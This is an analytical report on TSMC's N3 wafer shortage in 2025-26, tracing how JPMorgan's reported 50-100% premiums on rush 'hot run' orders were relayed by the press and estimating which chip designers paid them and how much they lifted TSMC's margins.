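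Wei described a much larger gap on 20 November, at the Semiconductor Industry Association's awards ceremony in San Jose. Nenni reposted a press account of the speech in *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*. Wei said TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to consume. He summed up the shortage as "Not enough, not enough, still not enough" and joked that he had thought of wearing a T-shirt reading "No more wafers".

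Wei's remark most naturally means that customers wanted about three times what TSMC could make. He did not say which processes he was counting or when customers planned to use the wafers. If he meant N3 alone, demand would have been at least 420,000 wafers a month, based on JPMorgan's lower estimate of capacity at the end of 2026. This is more than two and a half times the total Nvidia had requested.

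Wei's remark also can't apply equally to everything TSMC calls advanced, a category that starts at 7 nanometres, because JPMorgan described some of the company's 7-nanometre-class lines as idle. Wei was probably adding up customers' plans for several years, which may have included overlapping or inflated requests. The remark is good evidence that TSMC considered the shortage severe, but it doesn't reliably show how large the shortage was.

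### Stopgaps

TSMC did not plan to build another N3 factory in Taiwan. According to JPMorgan, it was keeping the space in its new factories in Kaohsiung and Hsinchu for N2 and A16, a later process derived from N2. It looked for extra N3 output mainly in factories that it already had:

| Source of extra N3 output | Wafers a month | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Converting 4-nanometre lines at Fab 18 in Tainan | about 25,000 | by the end of 2026 |
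| Running some N3 steps on idle N6 and N7 lines | 5,000 to 10,000 | late 2026 |
| Second phase of the Arizona factory | 10,000 | early 2027 |

Fudzilla did not give a separate date for the first measure, but JPMorgan's forecast for the end of 2026 appears to include it. The two measures in Taiwan total 30,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. If they account for all the growth in JPMorgan's forecast, N3 capacity was about 105,000 to 115,000 wafers a month in late 2025, and TSMC was planning to raise it by roughly 30%.

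Converting 4-nanometre lines to N3 was the larger of the two. TSMC's 4-nanometre process, a refinement of N5, shares much of its equipment with N3, so TSMC could convert a line faster than it could build a factory. However, a converted line no longer makes 4-nanometre chips, and Nvidia was still selling Blackwell accelerators that needed them. TSMC therefore had to convert lines at the pace its customers moved to newer chip generations.

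The second measure was to move some of the later production steps out of the N3 factory, which frees machines there and lets TSMC start more wafers. Factories make a chip's transistors first, in the front end of the process, and then add layers of metal wiring in the back end. The upper layers of wiring are much coarser than the transistors, so older machines elsewhere can make some of them.

Chen's sources said TSMC was already doing something like this in November 2025, sending partly finished N3 wafers from Tainan to its 7-nanometre lines in Taichung, in central Taiwan, then bringing them back for completion, all under ultra-clean conditions. Fudzilla placed the idle lines at Fab 14 in Tainan. Chen's location is more likely to be right, because Taichung is TSMC's main site for 7-nanometre production.

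Moving wafers between cities increases output but adds transport and handling, which can lengthen the manufacturing cycle. Chen put the cycle for Rubin at six to seven months, well above the 14 to 20 weeks typical of advanced wafers, although that figure may include packaging and testing.

Most of the additional capacity would arrive too late for customers who needed chips in the first half of 2026. With a six-month cycle, even a wafer started in January would not become a finished accelerator until July. Customers with N3 lots in production, or with starts already booked, could get chips sooner by paying for a hot run.

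## What JPMorgan reported, November 2025 to March 2026

JPMorgan writes its stock research for clients, so most of what the public knows about the rush premiums comes from news summaries of the bank's notes. Some of those summaries drew on other summaries. Between November 2025 and early April 2026, the press covered four notes that mentioned rush orders at TSMC. The reported premium hardly changed across the four, but the accounts differed much more on how many wafers it applied to and which process was used to make them.

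### The November survey

The first note had reached the press by 11 November 2025, four days after Jensen Huang's visit to Tainan. It drew on a supply-chain survey, or channel check, in which analysts ask companies that buy from TSMC, sell to it or work alongside it what they are seeing, and build an estimate from the answers. Taiwan's Commercial Times reported the results, and Sohail summarised them in English for Wccftech. Some customers had offered 50% to 100% above the regular price to secure their delivery times. These rush orders, known as hot runs, accounted for 10% of "total capacity".

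Fudzilla put the share at about 10% of production and reported premiums "of up to double the normal price". The article almost certainly meant that the total price doubled, which matches Sohail's figure, although a premium of twice the normal price would literally triple the total. It also calls Nvidia "Fidelity", apparently because of a poor translation from Chinese, but the translation does not seem to have affected the numbers, since they match Sohail's. Both articles draw on the same JPMorgan report, so their agreement shows only that they copied it consistently.

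The two accounts differ on whether customers had paid the higher prices. Sohail's text describes customers as offering them, while Fudzilla and Sohail's subheading describe customers as paying them. JPMorgan reported a share of capacity for hot runs and counted them among the reasons for TSMC's high margins, so it must have meant orders that TSMC had accepted.

### The 10% share

Neither article makes clear whether the 10% refers to N3 or to everything TSMC makes. "Total capacity" suggests the whole company, but both articles are about the N3 shortage, and Sohail's subheading applies the premium to customers' "3nm orders".

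The company-wide reading is very unlikely, because if a tenth of all TSMC's wafers had been urgent N3 orders, they would have exceeded its entire N3 capacity. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month, and a tenth of that is roughly 140,000. JPMorgan's November figures imply N3 capacity of 105,000 to 115,000 wafers a month at the turn of the year, and GMT8 Press' *AI chip demand is too hot!*, an article from May 2026, put it at about 130,000.

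This report takes the 10% figure for rush orders to mean 10% of N3 output, which is the most likely meaning. It could also mean 10% of all advanced wafers, because N5 and its 4-nanometre variants were busy too. The figure is less likely to include older processes, because JPMorgan described some N6 and N7 lines as idle, and a customer gains little from priority on a line with short queues.

On that reading, TSMC was making roughly 10,000 to 13,000 rush wafers a month, or 400 to 500 full lots. If each lot took about two months, there would have been 800 to 1,000 hot lots in production at any time. FabTime recommends only one or two hand-carry lots for a factory, so even allowing for the size of TSMC's N3 site, most of these orders probably had the lower level of priority.

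### The January note and the headline

JPMorgan discussed rush orders again on 7 January 2026, in a note that raised its TSMC share price target from NT$1,700 to NT$2,100. Deep News' *AI Sets Strong Growth Path Again!*, published the next day, reported that JPMorgan expected a 50–100% premium on "numerous rush orders" to lift margins in the first half of the year. Its summary of the note gives no share of output and does not tie the premium to a process, but it includes JPMorgan's forecast that almost all AI accelerators would move to N3 in 2026, so N3 remains the most likely candidate.

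The most widely spread version, an article by Zuhair, came later in January. It named Gokul Hariharan as the analyst but cited Jukan, an account on X, so it was at least two steps removed from the bank's own text. It gave the premium as "up to" 100% rather than 50% to 100%, which is accurate but makes double the normal price sound typical. It also omitted the 10% share, so a reader could easily suppose that most of TSMC's customers were paying extra.

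Zuhair also presented the claim as coming from a new analysis. The analysis may have been new, but Wccftech itself had published the same finding two months earlier, in Sohail's article. In May, GMT8 Press correctly dated the reports of 100% premiums on urgent 3-nanometre orders to the previous year.

Zuhair made a more basic mistake in writing that TSMC's production lines were "experiencing a 'hot run'", as if the term described a condition of the factory. A hot run is a type of order, and it saves time only while most other lots lack the same priority.

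Zuhair added that expedited production brought in a significant portion of TSMC's revenue, but JPMorgan's November figures suggest that the portion was modest. N3 supplied 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025. If a tenth of N3 wafers carried a premium of 50% to 100%, and N3 wafers otherwise cost the same, rush orders brought in about 4% to 5% of wafer revenue. That includes the normal price of the wafers, which TSMC would have earned anyway.

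The claim changed again when other sites picked it up. GizChina's *TSMC, 2nm chips so in demand that some pay 100% more* follows Zuhair's article almost point by point but applies the premium to 2-nanometre chips. Nothing in the accounts of JPMorgan's notes supports this. The error may have come from the caption to Zuhair's lead picture, which mentions a separate story about 2-nanometre price rises. GizChina also called the hot run a "regime" and wrote that customers had agreed to double production costs. At most, the price the customer pays doubles. TSMC's cost of making the wafer rises by much less, since otherwise the service would not be worth selling.

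### Two tiers in March

JPMorgan's 24 March note, which answered ten common questions from investors, had the most informative wording. According to Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan wrote that the share of urgent orders was rising and that these orders included both hot runs and super hot runs. Wallstreetcn's account gave the premium as "50%/100%", whereas earlier accounts gave a range.

The slash suggests two fixed premiums, 50% for a hot run and 100% for a super hot run, but Wallstreetcn never matches the percentages to the services. It names the services in a passage on margins and gives the percentages in a later passage on prices. The slash could also be a careless way of writing a range. However, Tower Semiconductor quoted premiums of 50% and 100% for its two levels of priority in 2025, so two fixed premiums would not be strange.

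If this reading is right, the range of 50% to 100% reflects a price list with two speeds, a hot run at a 50% premium and a super hot run at 100%, rather than customers bidding against one another. The average premium would be 55% if there were nine hot runs for every super hot run, and 75% if there were equal numbers. The practical limits on top-priority lots suggest that the average was nearer to 50% than to 100%.

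According to Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan did not give a figure for the rising share of hot lots. If hot lots made up about 10% of N3 output in November, the increase would have taken them above the top of FabTime's recommended range.

In its March note, JPMorgan also distinguished rush premiums from TSMC's general prices. It thought rumours of a new price rise merely repeated the 6% to 10% increase that customers had agreed to in 2025. It still expected TSMC's blended average selling price, across all wafers and customers, to rise by about 20% in 2026. It attributed this to more urgent orders, more N3 wafers for high-performance computing, and more contracts that fixed prices for several years.

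That forecast is poor evidence for the rush premiums, because the average had been rising at the same rate without them. On TSMC's earnings call of 15 January, Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that the average had risen by around 20% in 2025, for the second year running. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, replied that it rises with every new process because each one costs more than the last. Rush orders can't have contributed much to the increase in 2024, when N3 was less scarce and the only reports of premiums at TSMC concerned Chinese customers.

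In a note that the press covered on 3 April, JPMorgan again forecast growth of about 20% in the average wafer price, but explained it differently. GMT8 Press' *JP Morgan* summarised the reasons as a greater share of N3 and N2 wafers, more high-performance computing within N3, and the 6% to 10% price rise. JPMorgan cited urgent wafers separately, as one of several reasons to expect strong margins, and gave no premium or share for them. It also expected N3 utilisation to exceed 120% in 2026, meaning that TSMC would get over a fifth more out of its N3 lines than their rated output, and priority is worth most when lines are that full.

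The table sets the versions side by side.

| Account | Premium | Share of output | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail, November 2025 | about 50% to 100% | 10% of "total capacity" | 3 nm |
| Fudzilla, 11 November 2025 | up to 100% (as probably meant) | about 10% of production | N3, from context |
| Deep News, 8 January 2026 | 50% to 100% | "numerous" orders | not stated |
| Zuhair, January 2026 | up to 100% | not stated | not stated |
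| GizChina, after Zuhair | up to 100% | not stated | 2 nm, in error |
| Wallstreetcn, 24 March 2026 | "50%/100%" | rising | not stated |
| GMT8 Press, 3 April 2026 | not stated | growing demand | not stated |

### How far the claim can be trusted

The evidence that TSMC charged a high premium for speed is stronger than the evidence for how many wafers were sold at that premium. TrendForce and DIGITIMES had reported a 40% premium for super hot runs in 2024, independently of JPMorgan, and other foundries' contracts and price lists show that such fees are normal in the industry. But every account of a 50% to 100% premium at TSMC, or of it applying to about 10% of wafers, traces back to JPMorgan.

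Zhitong's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), published on 3 April, wrongly suggests that a second bank predicted strong margins for TSMC, partly because of urgent wafers. Its headline credits Morgan Stanley with the forecast, but its opening lines attribute the same research to JPMorgan. The target price of NT$2,400, the revenue forecasts and the capital spending estimate are identical to those in GMT8 Press' summary of the JPMorgan note. The mix-up probably arose because the two banks' Chinese names begin with the same characters.

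As far as the published accounts show, other analysts and reporters who studied the shortage did not find the rush premiums. Nomura issued a note on TSMC on 7 January, the same day as JPMorgan. In Deep News's coverage of the two notes, JPMorgan cited rush orders as a support for margins, while Nomura cited a possible rise of 5% to 10% in the base prices of N5 and N3. Chen, who had his own industry sources and reported from the restaurant where Huang dined with TSMC's executives, described the shortage in detail in November but did not mention rush fees.

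These omissions are only weak evidence against JPMorgan's figures, because a news summary leaves out most of a bank's note, and an analyst who had never asked about hot runs would have had no reason to write about them. But the omissions do mean that nobody outside JPMorgan has publicly checked the figures.

The bank's four notes do not amount to four separate findings. The January premium is the same as the November one and may come from the same survey. The March note is the most likely to contain new information, because it distinguished two types of order and reported that their share was rising. JPMorgan has not published how many companies it asked, or whether they were paying the premiums themselves or had heard about them from others. Secondhand accounts would be much weaker evidence, since a supplier may know that a factory is full of urgent lots without knowing what anyone paid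 for them.

JPMorgan's contacts evidently knew what was happening inside TSMC's factories. In November, the bank described how TSMC was getting more N3 wafers from existing lines. Chen's sources and, in January, TSMC itself confirmed the outline of that account.

JPMorgan's numbers were less reliable. In November it expected N3 capacity to reach 140,000 to 145,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Within days Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to aim for 160,000 to 170,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *After Jensen Huang's visit to Taiwan and his request for "production capacity"* (2025). JPMorgan's forecast was 147,000 in early January and rose to 165,000 to 170,000 in March, close to Morgan Stanley's earlier figure. On 7 January JPMorgan also forecast that TSMC would spend about $48 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026. Eight days later TSMC announced a budget of $52 billion to $56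 billion.

Some of this was because TSMC changed its plans. In November JPMorgan reported that the company would not build another N3 factory in Taiwan. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 April, C.C. Wei said that the company does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but he then announced a new N3 factory in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. TSMC may not yet have made that decision in November, so JPMorgan could hardly have known about it. Even so, if estimates of N3 capacity could differ by 20,000 wafers a month, the 10% figure for rush orders should carry a wide margin too. Analysts can track capacity through equipment orders and building work, but the share of lots with priority is visible mainly to TSMC.

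The finding also suited JPMorgan's view of the stock. The bank recommended buying TSMC throughout this period and raised its target price in January and again in April, each time citing rush orders as one reason for better margins. Its positive view gave it a reason to mention rush orders, which a sceptical analyst might have dismissed as a temporary windfall. This is not evidence that JPMorgan invented or inflated the premiums, and an analyst who covers a company for years has a reputation to protect.

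TSMC has neither confirmed nor denied the claim. Hariharan asked the first two questions on the January call, about whether demand for AI chips would last and about expansion in Arizona. Nobody on the call mentioned hot runs or rush fees. Simpson came closest by asking about average prices, and Huang replied that higher profitability came mainly from high utilisation, productivity and sharing capacity between processes. The omission is weak evidence against the claim, because TSMC refuses to discuss what it charges.

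In April, Wei said that although capacity was tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." This does not necessarily mean that customers couldn't pay to go first. Wei was talking about how TSMC shares out its capacity, and a hot run need only affect delivery dates. A company that offered everyone the same rush service at the same price could also say in good faith that it had no favourites, even if only the richest customers could afford it.

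TSMC's published accounts do not settle the question either. The company reports revenue by process and product type, so it counts a rush order for an N3 accelerator in the same two categories as an ordinary one.

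## Which chip designers were said to pay, and why double could be worth it

None of the published accounts of JPMorgan's research names a customer that paid a rush premium. The two names usually attached to the claim, Nvidia and AMD, came from Zuhair, who thought they were "without a doubt" in line for faster production and noted that Nvidia releases new products about every nine months. RobotDyn's *TSMC’s Chip Demand Spurs Double-Payment Frenzy Amid AI Surge* later presented this guess as something "analysts believe". JPMorgan's sales desk also named no customers in its 14 January message to clients, *JPM APAC Technology* (2026), which mentions only "~10% expedited orders at significantly higher prices".

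Nvidia and AMD are sensible guesses because both design AI accelerators and buy N3 wafers. But so do several other well-funded companies with deadlines to meet, and the rush orders that reporters have linked to Nvidia were for other processes.

### Who had booked N3

By November 2025, Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all reserved N3 capacity, according to Fudzilla, which also listed Google's TPU, ordered through Broadcom, among the products. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, the SemiAnalysis research that The Decoder summarised, added AMD and Intel and gave more detail on what each company was making. The main customers were:

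| Designer | N3 products | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPUs, Vera processors, networking chips | Rubin entering volume production |
| Google, with Broadcom | Seventh- and eighth-generation TPUs | Seventh generation in production since 2025 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 accelerators | First production wafers starting |
| AMD | MI350 accelerators, parts of the MI400 | MI350 already on N3 |
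| Apple | iPhone and Mac processors, a modem | Long-standing N3 customer |
| Qualcomm and MediaTek | Flagship phone processors | Established on N3, phone demand weakening |

Nvidia, Google and Amazon each had an accelerator to launch or expand in 2026, so they had reason to hurry. TrendForce cited press reports that TSMC had begun volume production of Nvidia's Rubin early in the year and that mass shipments could start in the third quarter. Amazon planned a large increase in Trainium3 output for the second half. Google needed many more TPUs for itself and for outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic.

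The phone companies are harder to rule out than Zuhair suggests. According to Chiam and colleagues, consumer electronics drove most of the demand for N3 until early 2026. Phone and PC chips therefore still filled most of the N3 lines when JPMorgan first reported the 10% share in November 2025.

Estimates of AI chips' share of N3 in 2026 vary widely. Chiam and colleagues expected just under 60% of output, including the processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. TrendForce put the share at 36% of capacity, possibly because it used a narrower definition. If rush orders made up 10% of N3 output and only AI chip designers placed them, those designers were rushing between a sixth and more than a quarter of their N3 wafers. The proportion would have been higher in late 2025, when AI's share was smaller. That is a lot for a service meant for exceptions, so either some phone or PC chip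 designers paid too, or JPMorgan's 10% is too high or covers more than N3.

The size of the orders makes it likely that at least one big customer paid. A tenth of N3 output was roughly 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month. Chiam and colleagues expected all phone chip designers together to start 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, or about 36,000 a month. A few small companies, such as designers of cryptocurrency-mining chips, could hardly have bought 10,000 a month.

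### Nvidia's earlier rush orders

The trade press has repeatedly linked Nvidia to super hot runs, first in September 2022, as new US limits on exports of its A100 and H100 accelerators were taking effect. SemiMedia's *Nvidia is said to have placed an urgent order with TSMC* (2022) reported that Nvidia had paid TSMC to bring forward products due in 2023, cutting the delivery time from five or six months to two or three. Industry sources thought these were A100s for China, which Nvidia could still ship through Hong Kong for a limited time. The order was for about 5,000 "pieces", which could mean wafers or finished chips. It would be more than fifty times larger if they were wafers.

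The report is also evidence of how much time a super hot run can save. It describes a cut of about half for an AI accelerator, similar to the cut in the 2021 reports on car chips. However, this is based on the expected delivery time, not a measured result.

In May 2023, DIGITIMES reported that urgent orders from Nvidia had almost filled TSMC's 5-nanometre lines. That December, Chen and Shen, in *TSMC lands rush orders for Nvidia China-bound processors*, described another set of super hot runs, with deliveries due to begin in early 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC to Expedite Production of NVIDIA’s Specialized Chips for China* (2023) relayed a similar story from ijiwei and explained that the US had tightened its export rules and Nvidia was preparing less powerful chips that it could still sell in China.

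Paying for priority did not always work. In July 2025, when the US allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, another reduced-performance chip for China, TSMC's 4-nanometre lines were full. It was hard to get priority for the H20 even with super hot runs, according to a Commercial Times report cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025).

None of these reports concerns N3, and all but the one from May 2023 concern China. Export rules gave Nvidia an unusually strong reason to hurry, because it might be unable to sell a chip to the customer who ordered it if the rules changed before the chip arrived. The Chinese designers who reportedly offered 40% extra in 2024 had a similar motive. Rubin's main buyers were American cloud companies, so Nvidia would have needed a different reason to rush it. Nvidia's history shows that it knows the service and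 has probably used it, but not that it paid for N3 hot runs in 2025 or 2026.

### The H200 request

A large order from China around the new year looked like another candidate for rush production. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 accelerators for 2026, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters report. One source said Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more, with work probably starting in the second quarter. The US had just approved the exports and China had yet to accept them, so Nvidia again had reason to deliver before either government changed its position.

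However, Reuters did not mention hot runs, and neither did *NVIDIA Needs a Supply Chain 'Miracle' From TSMC*, Zuhair's article about the same orders. The dates don't fit JPMorgan's first report, which appeared in November, before President Trump approved H200 sales in December. The H200 also belongs to an older generation of accelerators and uses a 4-nanometre process. H200 demand could at most have added to the urgent orders JPMorgan described in January and March.

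Even that became less likely as the year went on. In March, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved its TSMC capacity to Rubin, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output*. On 17 March, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had new orders and was restarting production, as Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) reported. But in July a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

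By mid-August, the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Those 20,000 chips were about 1% of the orders that Reuters had reported. Nvidia's existing stock was many times larger than that shipment, so it had little need to pay TSMC a rush premium to supply it.

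### What a doubled wafer price adds to a chip

An accelerator designer can afford a 100% premium much more easily than a phone chip designer can. The calculation starts with the number of chips that fit on a wafer. A common approximation is:

N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the chip's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, this gives about 64 chips of 800 mm², close to the largest size that lithography machines can print, or about 640 chips of 100 mm², a plausible size for a phone processor.

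The example below assumes an N3 wafer costs $28,000, the middle of JPMorgan's range. The chip sizes and yields are also assumptions, not figures for any particular product.

| | AI accelerator | Phone processor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 800 mm² | 100 mm² |
| Chips per wafer | 64 | 640 |
| Yield | 70% | 85% |
| Processor chips per product | 2 | 1 |
| Finished products per wafer | 22 | 544 |
| Wafer cost per product | $1,270 | $51 |
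| Extra cost at a 50% premium | $640 | $26 |
| Extra cost at a 100% premium | $1,270 | $51 |

Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers around $27,000 for an H200, according to BNN Bloomberg. An extra $1,270 is just under 5% of that. The comparison is rough, because the H200 has only one large processor chip and is made on an older, cheaper process. Newer accelerators probably sell for more, which would make the premium a smaller share of the price.

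But 22 accelerators per wafer may be an overestimate. Chiam and colleagues estimated that about 109,000 wafers taken from phone chips would make 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUs, which is only about 6 GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer. They may have assumed lower yields or included the other N3 chips that Nvidia sells with each GPU, such as Vera processors. By their figures, doubling the wafer price would add about $4,400 to the cost of each Rubin GPU and $2,000 to each TPU. The GPU increase is 16% of the H200's price, which is significant but still affordable for a designer.

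A 100% premium would be very expensive for Qualcomm and MediaTek, which sell processors to phone makers. An extra $51 would be 5% of a processor's price only if the chip sold for about $1,000, as much as an entire high-end phone. Even to keep it to 16%, the chip would have to sell for more than $300. Apple sells the whole phone, and $51 is about 5% of the price of a $1,000 iPhone, so cost alone does not rule Apple out as a possible payer.

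### What the saved weeks are worth

Receiving the money from a sale earlier is not enough to justify the premium. Suppose a super hot run saves three months, as in the 2022 report on Nvidia, and the designer's cost of capital is 10% a year. Selling a $27,000 accelerator three months sooner is then worth about $675, roughly half of the $1,270 premium. A designer that would have sold the same accelerators anyway would therefore lose money by paying double.

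The premium makes more sense if a designer would lose sales by delivering chips late. If the designer makes a profit of $13,500 on each accelerator, half the selling price, doubling the wafer price pays for itself when it saves about one sale in 11. If each wafer yielded only six accelerators, it would have to save nearly one in three.

A designer that delivered late could lose a long-term customer as well as one order, because AI companies were choosing between Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It is less clear that a delay put many immediate sales at risk during the shortage. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, which were almost two generations old. In such a market, an accelerator that arrives three months late still finds a buyer, though perhaps not the original customer.

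Speed is worth most at the start of a product's life, because volume sales can't begin until engineers have checked the first wafers for faults and large customers have used them to test their own systems. A 100% premium on ten lots of 25 wafers would add $7 million to the bill. If the rush order brought the launch forward by four weeks, a designer that expected to sell 10,000 accelerators a week at $27,000 each could begin making $270 million in weekly sales that much sooner.

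But JPMorgan reported too many rush orders for them to be only early test lots. A tenth of N3 output is 400 to 500 lots a month, far more than the designers in the table would need to test their new products. Most rush wafers must have been ordinary production, and paying double for those is hard to justify unless the designer would lose sales from a delay. A 50% premium, which adds about $640 to each accelerator in the example, is easier to justify.

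### When packaging and memory are ready

Getting wafers sooner helps a designer only if it can turn them into finished products. In January 2026, JPMorgan expected TSMC to raise its CoWoS packaging capacity from 68,000 wafers a month to 115,000 by the end of the year and still fall 15–20% short of demand, according to Deep News. If a designer can package only 80 of every 100 accelerators it wants to make, getting the processor chips for all 100 early does not help it ship more.

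A hot run would have sped up only the wafers for Nvidia's H200, which also depended on CoWoS packaging and memory. Nvidia was at least 1.3 million H200s short. With one large chip in each and about 45 good chips per wafer, it needed roughly 29,000 more wafers, less than a fifth of the monthly 4- and 5-nanometre capacity that TSMC was planning in 2024. Zuhair argued that CoWoS was a tighter limit than wafers. The contents page of TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* also lists a shortage of the H200's memory and priority for newer products in both advanced wafers and CoWoS.

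Analysts disagreed about how serious the packaging shortage was by the spring. Chiam and colleagues thought it was easing and that N3 wafers had become the main bottleneck. TSMC was planning its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it could make, and customers had alternatives, such as the packaging company Amkor, which Nvidia had used for the H200s meant for China. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described packaging as still severely short, with slight relief only by 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also suggests continued pressure. Packaging was probably less scarce than N3 wafers but still scarce enough to delay some designers.

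Memory could cause the same delay. Chiam and colleagues expected it to become the next major constraint. Nvidia wanted unusually fast memory for Rubin, and suppliers were struggling to make enough to specification. A Rubin wafer that left the factory early might therefore have waited for memory instead. According to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, Broadcom was also short of optical components and circuit boards in December 2026, which can delay finished products even when the chips are available.

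These shortages make Nvidia a more plausible payer than its rivals. According to TrendForce, Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging, memory and other components early, while companies such as Google lacked some of the parts they needed. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* reports that UBS estimated Nvidia's demand for CoWoS packaging at 678,000 wafers in 2026. That is around 60% of the roughly 1.1 million wafers that JPMorgan's forecasts imply TSMC could package that year. With that much packaging, Nvidia had the best chance of using early wafers immediately. However, its early planning should also have reduced its need for rush orders.

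Phone processors need neither CoWoS nor high-bandwidth memory, so their designers could more easily sell chips that arrived early. But rising prices for ordinary memory were making phones more expensive. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% that year, so Qualcomm and MediaTek had little reason to pay extra for faster delivery.

A hot run is most worthwhile for an accelerator designer when everything except the wafers is ready. Suppose a company has memory and a packaging slot for 1,100 accelerators in June, but the two lots of wafers it needs are not due until July. Paying double for those lots costs an extra $1.4 million, and the finished accelerators sell for about $30 million. If the company misses the slot and cannot get another until autumn, wafers that are a few weeks late delay the sales by several months. A hot run can also be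 worthwhile when a factory accident ruins a lot and the designer needs a replacement in time for packaging. In both cases the designer needs to rush only the late lots and can get the rest of its wafers at the normal speed and price.

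## What the premiums did to TSMC's margins in 2026

TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. JPMorgan attributed part of the rise to rush orders. A rush premium is nearly all profit, because a rushed wafer costs TSMC little more to make than an ordinary one. But few wafers carried the premium. If a tenth of N3 wafers did, which is probably what JPMorgan meant, the premiums added between 0.5 and 1 percentage point to the margin, less than the fall in the Taiwan dollar added.

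### The arithmetic of a premium

Suppose TSMC has revenue of 1 at normal prices and a gross margin of M, so that its production costs are 1 − M. Customers who account for a share s of that revenue then pay a premium p for speed, which raises revenue to 1 + s × p. If the faster service costs TSMC nothing extra, its costs stay at 1 − M and the new margin is:

M′ = 1 − (1 − M)/(1 + s × p)

If TSMC's margin were 60% and rush orders made up 10% of revenue before premiums, a 50% premium on those orders would raise revenue from 100 to 105 while costs stayed at 40, giving a margin of 65/105, or 61.9%. A 100% premium would raise revenue to 110 and the margin to 63.6%.

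That calculation treats JPMorgan's 10% as a share of everything TSMC sells. If it is instead a share of N3 sales, which made up 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, it comes to only 2.8% of the total, and the margin rises from 60% to 60.6% or 61.1%. The table adds two readings that fall in between.

| What the 10% refers to | Share of revenue (s) | Margin at a 50% premium | Margin at a 100% premium |
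|---|---|---|---|
| All wafers | 10% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| All advanced wafers (7 nm and below) | 7.7% | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| N3 and N5 | 6.3% | 61.2% | 62.4% |
| N3 only | 2.8% | 60.6% | 61.1% |

The gain more than triples from the last row of the table to the first, but only about doubles when the premium rises from 50% to 100%. An investor estimating TSMC's profit would therefore learn more from finding out which wafers JPMorgan was counting than exactly what customers paid. All the figures are slightly too high because the table uses shares of wafer revenue alone, and packaging and other services bring in a tenth or more of TSMC's revenue.

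Counting wafers gives a similar answer to the formula's N3 row, which implies that premiums would have made up 1.4% to 2.8% of revenue. A tenth of N3 output was roughly 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month, or 30,000 to 39,000 a quarter. At normal prices of $26,000 to $30,000 a wafer, premiums of 50% to 100% would have brought in $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. That is 1% to 3% of TSMC's revenue of $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

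The assumption that priority costs TSMC nothing is also generous, because urgent lots can reduce total output. When a tenth of N3 wafers carry a 50% premium, TSMC earns 5% more revenue from N3, but it would lose that gain if N3 output fell by just under 5%. At a 100% premium, the break-even loss is about 9%. DeJong and Wu's simulations produced output losses almost that large, so a foundry that accepted too many super hot runs could charge high premiums and still make less money.

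### TSMC's results and JPMorgan's forecast

TSMC gives its main reasons for each change in margin on its quarterly earnings calls. The first figures below come from TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the October call.

| Quarter | Gross margin | N3 share of wafer revenue | TSMC's main reasons for the change |
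|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% | 23% | Lower costs and higher utilisation, partly offset by the exchange rate and overseas factories |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% | 28% | Lower costs, exchange rate, higher utilisation |
| Q1 2026 | 66.2% | 25% | Lower costs, higher utilisation, exchange rate |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7% | 30% | Lower costs and higher utilisation, partly offset by overseas factories |
| Q3 2026 | 66.4% | 33% | Start of large-scale N2 production |

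In January 2026, TSMC forecast a margin of 63% to 65% for the first quarter. By 24 March, JPMorgan expected the margin for the first half of the year to reach the high 60s or even 70%, according to Wallstreetcn. The first-half margin was about 67%, towards the lower end of JPMorgan's range but well above TSMC's January forecast.

JPMorgan's margin forecast was correct, but this is weak evidence of how much the rush premiums mattered. The bank gave several other reasons for its forecast, including strong demand for advanced processes, a favourable exchange rate and the use of idle N7 and 28-nanometre equipment for newer processes. It also expected TSMC's depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on its factories and machines, to grow by 19% while revenue grew by more than 30%. The published account does not divide the gain among these causes, so rush orders may have contributed very little.

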